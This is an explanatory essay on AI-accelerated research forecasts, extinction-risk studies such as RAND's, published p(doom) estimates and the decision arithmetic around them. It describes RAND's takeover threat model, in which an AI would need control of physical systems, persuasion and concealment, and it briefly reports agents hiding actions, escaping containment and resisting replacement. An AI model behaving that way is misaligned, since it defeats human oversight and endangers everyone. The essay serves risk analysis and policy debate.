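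Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was a study by METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing researchers and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

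Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. She attributes AI progress to more computing power and better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

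Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also computers to run experiments on. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

$$\text{progress in methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}$$

With the same computers, tripling the left side of the equation requires nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which is consistent with her estimate, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

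Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
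| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own model, limited to cases in which AI now speeds up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 (median) |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make the date earlier. The agreement between the methods counts for less than it seems to, because they rely heavily on the same recent evidence from Anthropic. If Anthropic had an unusual year, most of the methods will be wrong.

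Outsiders can't check that evidence properly either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic understandably wanted to avoid helping its competitors, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point.

The group's dates have moved a lot. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, one forecaster lists median dates for AI at about the level of top experts: 2032 as of December 2024, 2031 as of April 2025, 2033 as of July and 2035 as of November. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for a lesser milestone, the automation of programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. It is hard to put much trust in the new dates, even though forecasters should change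 their minds when the evidence changes, because the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up the group now infers from METR's study.

### Google's different answer

Google DeepMind reached a very different conclusion about its own work a month earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, where "end-to-end" means the whole process from an idea to a better model. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work but that humans remained involved.

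These findings don't contradict METR's, because they concern different companies. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic sped up less than it seemed. Neither company's result is a forecast. Google described its research up to October, whereas Lifland and colleagues projected what would happen if Anthropic's recent trend continued.

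Google's position had become less clear by the end of November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI that helps improve AI with much of the quality and speed of the Gemini 4 releases. Google had released four versions in five weeks. The laboratory may have changed quickly after October, but a company can also release models more often without its best model improving faster. An executive talking to a newspaper also has more reason to stress such gains than people writing a safety report, who have reason to be cautious about them.

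On balance, the evidence makes Bengio's time frame look reasonable, and perhaps slow. Lifland and colleagues think AI that beats top experts could well arrive before October 2028, the most urgent date Bengio gave.

The forecasters were predicting when superintelligence would arrive, not when people would die. Even if it were certain to arrive in 2027, a 1% chance of it killing everyone by 2036 would still mean a 1% chance of extinction within ten years. An early arrival raises the risk mainly by leaving less time to prepare.

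METR also treated speed and danger separately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

RAND, an American institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. The paper examines whether an AI with the goal of killing everyone could achieve it. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.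 They considered only disasters that might kill every human.

They examined three threats:

| Threat | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably could not cause extinction, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world |
| Engineered disease | A plausible extinction threat, but the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves |
| Changes to the climate | Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction; industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could |

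Vermeer expects that an all-out nuclear war would be cataclysmic, but that some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. He thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the species.

None of the scenarios could happen by accident, Vermeer writes, and each would be "immensely challenging to carry out". An AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
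- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to support it

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four would fail. The fourth is a serious obstacle until capable robots exist. Vermeer isn't wholly reassured by the list, though, because he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

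The study supports each side less than its title or Vermeer's might suggest. Sceptics could not rule out two of the routes to extinction, which is a problem for anyone who thinks extinction is physically impossible. But those who think a superintelligence could easily kill everyone have to explain how it would get past the obstacles. The team did not estimate the probability that an AI would try, and considered other people's estimates a poor guide to policy.

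The study also covered only known threats. A machine much cleverer than its opponents might find a method they hadn't thought of, though this is hard to use as an argument because nobody can examine an unknown method. The study did not cover Krueger's gradual disempowerment either.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a better objection. The Observatory, a group that tries to draw attention to such risks, argues that an AI already in control of the world could take as long as it liked and make people do some of the work, so survivors in remote places would only delay extinction. This is a good reply if control is lost for ever, but it doesn't show how an AI would gain control while governments could still resist, which is when most of the obstacles RAND describes would arise.

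### What the published probabilities mean

People who work on AI often call their estimate of the chance of disaster their "p(doom)", but they disagree about what counts as doom. The definition can greatly change the estimate. In a 2023 blog post, *My views on "doom"*, Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for an AI takeover, for the death of most humans and for humanity irreversibly damaging its own future, and the last was more than twice either of the others.

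Geoffrey Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that he put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. In 2023, Bengio told Australia's ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%, based partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade. The 1% in his October interview was far below the figure he had given when asked for his own estimate.

Two larger studies collected estimates from groups. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports what it calls the largest survey of its kind, covering 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which experts debated the risks with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary world events.

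| Who | What might happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2024 | Human extinction | Within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Bengio, 2023 | A catastrophic outcome | No date | About 20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | No date | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die | Within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
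| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Same | 46% |
| Grace and colleagues' researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| Karger and colleagues' AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Karger and colleagues' superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

Hubinger's estimate is the only one in the table for extinction within ten calendar years. The others cover longer periods, have no end date, or include outcomes in which people survive. The definition of extinction also varies. Karger and colleagues counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction, but Vermeer thinks humanity could recover from that number.

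Grace and colleagues worded their survey question differently for different researchers, and the answers varied with the wording. The median probability was 5% for AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment, but 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The second question covers only some of the ways the outcome could happen, so its probability can't be higher. The most likely explanation is that mentioning a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The survey is decent evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but its estimate of that risk is imprecise. Only a minority of the people invited took part, and many were experts in building AI rather than in forecasting.

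Philosophers have tried to make such estimates less arbitrary by breaking them into parts, as Bengio did in his FAQ. Cappelen (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, sorts the ways in which humanity might survive. AI may never become powerful enough, because of a scientific barrier or because people ban the research. Or it may become extremely powerful and still not destroy humanity, either because its goals prevent it or because people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is doomed only if all four stories fail:

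$$P(\text{doom}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times q_3 \times q_4$$

where each $q$ is the chance that one story fails, given that the stories before it have failed. Someone who sets every $q$ at 50% gets about 6%. At 90% the answer is 66%, and at 10% it is one in 10,000. The method is useful for finding out where two people disagree. It can't tell them who is right, and moderate differences in the inputs produce huge differences in the result.

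Hinton told CBS News in April 2025 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI taking over, but called the estimate "a wild guess".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on guesses like that. They consider three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use physics to predict an asteroid's path, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will behave. The third is personal judgement, and they argue that nobody has shown that people can judge such rare events well.

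A forecaster's record doesn't help much in judging probabilities this small. Suppose one person gives each of a hundred disasters a 1% chance, another gives each 0.01%, and the second is right. Most likely none of the disasters happens. The first person expected about one, so their record looks almost as good, although every one of their estimates was a hundred times too high. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled fairly quickly, and it isn't clear that their skill carries over to questions like this one.

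Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons that can persuade those who don't already share its beliefs, and that an expert's hunch with a percentage attached is not such a reason. I find this convincing as an argument against using the numbers, but it counts as much against a figure close enough to zero to ignore as it does against 10%.

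### What a 1% chance amounts to

Even if the chance of extinction were only Bengio's 1%, the expected loss would be enormous. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so

$$0.01 \times 8.2\ \text{billion} = 82\ \text{million expected deaths}$$

A one per cent chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive gives an expected 80 million deaths, about as many as in the Second World War. That figure is an average over a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies and a one per cent chance that everyone does, so it doesn't predict how many people will die. It also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, which some philosophers consider most of the loss.

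Spreading the risk over time makes it easier to compare with others. If the chance over ten years is $p$ and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is

$$1-(1-p)^{1/10}$$

A 1% chance of extinction over the decade is about 0.1% a year, and a 10% chance, just below Hubinger's estimate, is about 1% a year. An American's chance of dying on the road is a little over 0.01% a year. So even at the low figure, everyone, including people who never use AI, would face several times that risk.

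Arithmetic alone doesn't make a 1% risk unacceptable, however, because AI may also save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI postponed one in seven of those deaths over ten years, it would help about 86 million people, slightly more than the expected deaths from extinction. Vermeer argues against shutting down AI development on similar grounds. He writes that people care a great deal about its likely benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

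Bengio's side has two good answers. The first is that extinction is permanent, while a delayed medical advance can still arrive later, though too late for people who die in the meantime. The second is that there are other options besides superintelligence and no AI at all. Much useful medical AI needs no goals of its own, and Bengio thinks Scientist AI would keep many of the benefits. If he is wrong, those benefits become a much stronger reason to accept some risk.

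### The trouble with small invented numbers

A more basic objection is that this style of argument can justify almost anything. If the probability were 0.001% instead of 1%, there would still be 82,000 expected deaths, enough to support a large government programme. Anyone can invent a story in which humanity dies out, attach a tiny probability to it and demand action. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward that he can't quite rule out.

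The same argument can also be made against stopping AI. Someone could claim that stopping it carries a 1% risk of extinction, because AI might have prevented a terrible pandemic. Without evidence for either 1% figure, the two estimates of 82 million expected deaths cancel out.

Those who share Bengio's view often reply that engineers already take much smaller risks seriously. American and European regulators require aircraft makers to show that any failure that would bring down an airliner is "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per hour of flight. For nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. A 1% risk of extinction over ten years averages about one in 1,000 a year, ten times that benchmark. Core damage also often kills nobody, as at Three Mile Island in 1979.

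This comparison shows that 1% is large enough to matter. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because aviation and nuclear engineers have evidence for their numbers. They test parts until they break, record faults and work out how several faults could combine. Nobody can do that for a superintelligence, so if AI companies adopted aviation's strict limit, they would have no way to show that they had met it.

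The history of nuclear power provides a better reply. American regulators were licensing commercial reactors long before the first full study of accident probabilities appeared in 1975. They couldn't calculate the risk, but they knew how a reactor might fail, and they required strong containment buildings and backup cooling rather than banning reactors.

AI is in a partly similar position. Researchers have now seen agents hide what they were doing, break out of containment and resist decisions about their own replacement. These observations don't give a probability of extinction, but they make the danger different from one made up without evidence, which would deserve no special attention.

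### Decisions that don't need the number

Some measures make sense whether the chance of extinction is 10% or one in a million. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics, since these would protect people from other people as well as from AI. He also recommends AI safety research even to people who doubt the extinction argument, because it also reduces smaller and more certain harms. Better containment for AI agents makes sense at either probability too.

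Bengio's demand that companies show independent experts how they keep their systems safe also holds if nobody knows how large the risk is. A company that keeps building is acting on a belief that the risk is low enough, but it doesn't know the number either. Aviation regulators similarly require manufacturers to show that a new aircraft is safe. But this argument supports inspection and testing more clearly than it supports any particular standard, because no one yet knows what evidence would be enough to show that a superintelligence is safe.

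A long pause or a ban is harder to justify without some idea of the probabilities, because people would have to give up much more. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause, and then want governments to reach an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that letting a misaligned one design its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. Vermeer's team also concluded that extinction was possible, but it rejected a shutdown.

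An invented example shows what they would have to settle. Suppose superintelligence would save five million lives a year, so that delaying it by a year costs five million. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

$$\frac{5\ \text{million}}{8.2\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.06\ \text{percentage points}$$

To be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to remove about a sixth of the risk if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, but removing less than a hundredth would be enough if Hubinger's figure is right. So even people with very different estimates could agree to support a delay if they thought researchers would use the time well, or to oppose one if they expected careful companies to stop while reckless ones carried on.
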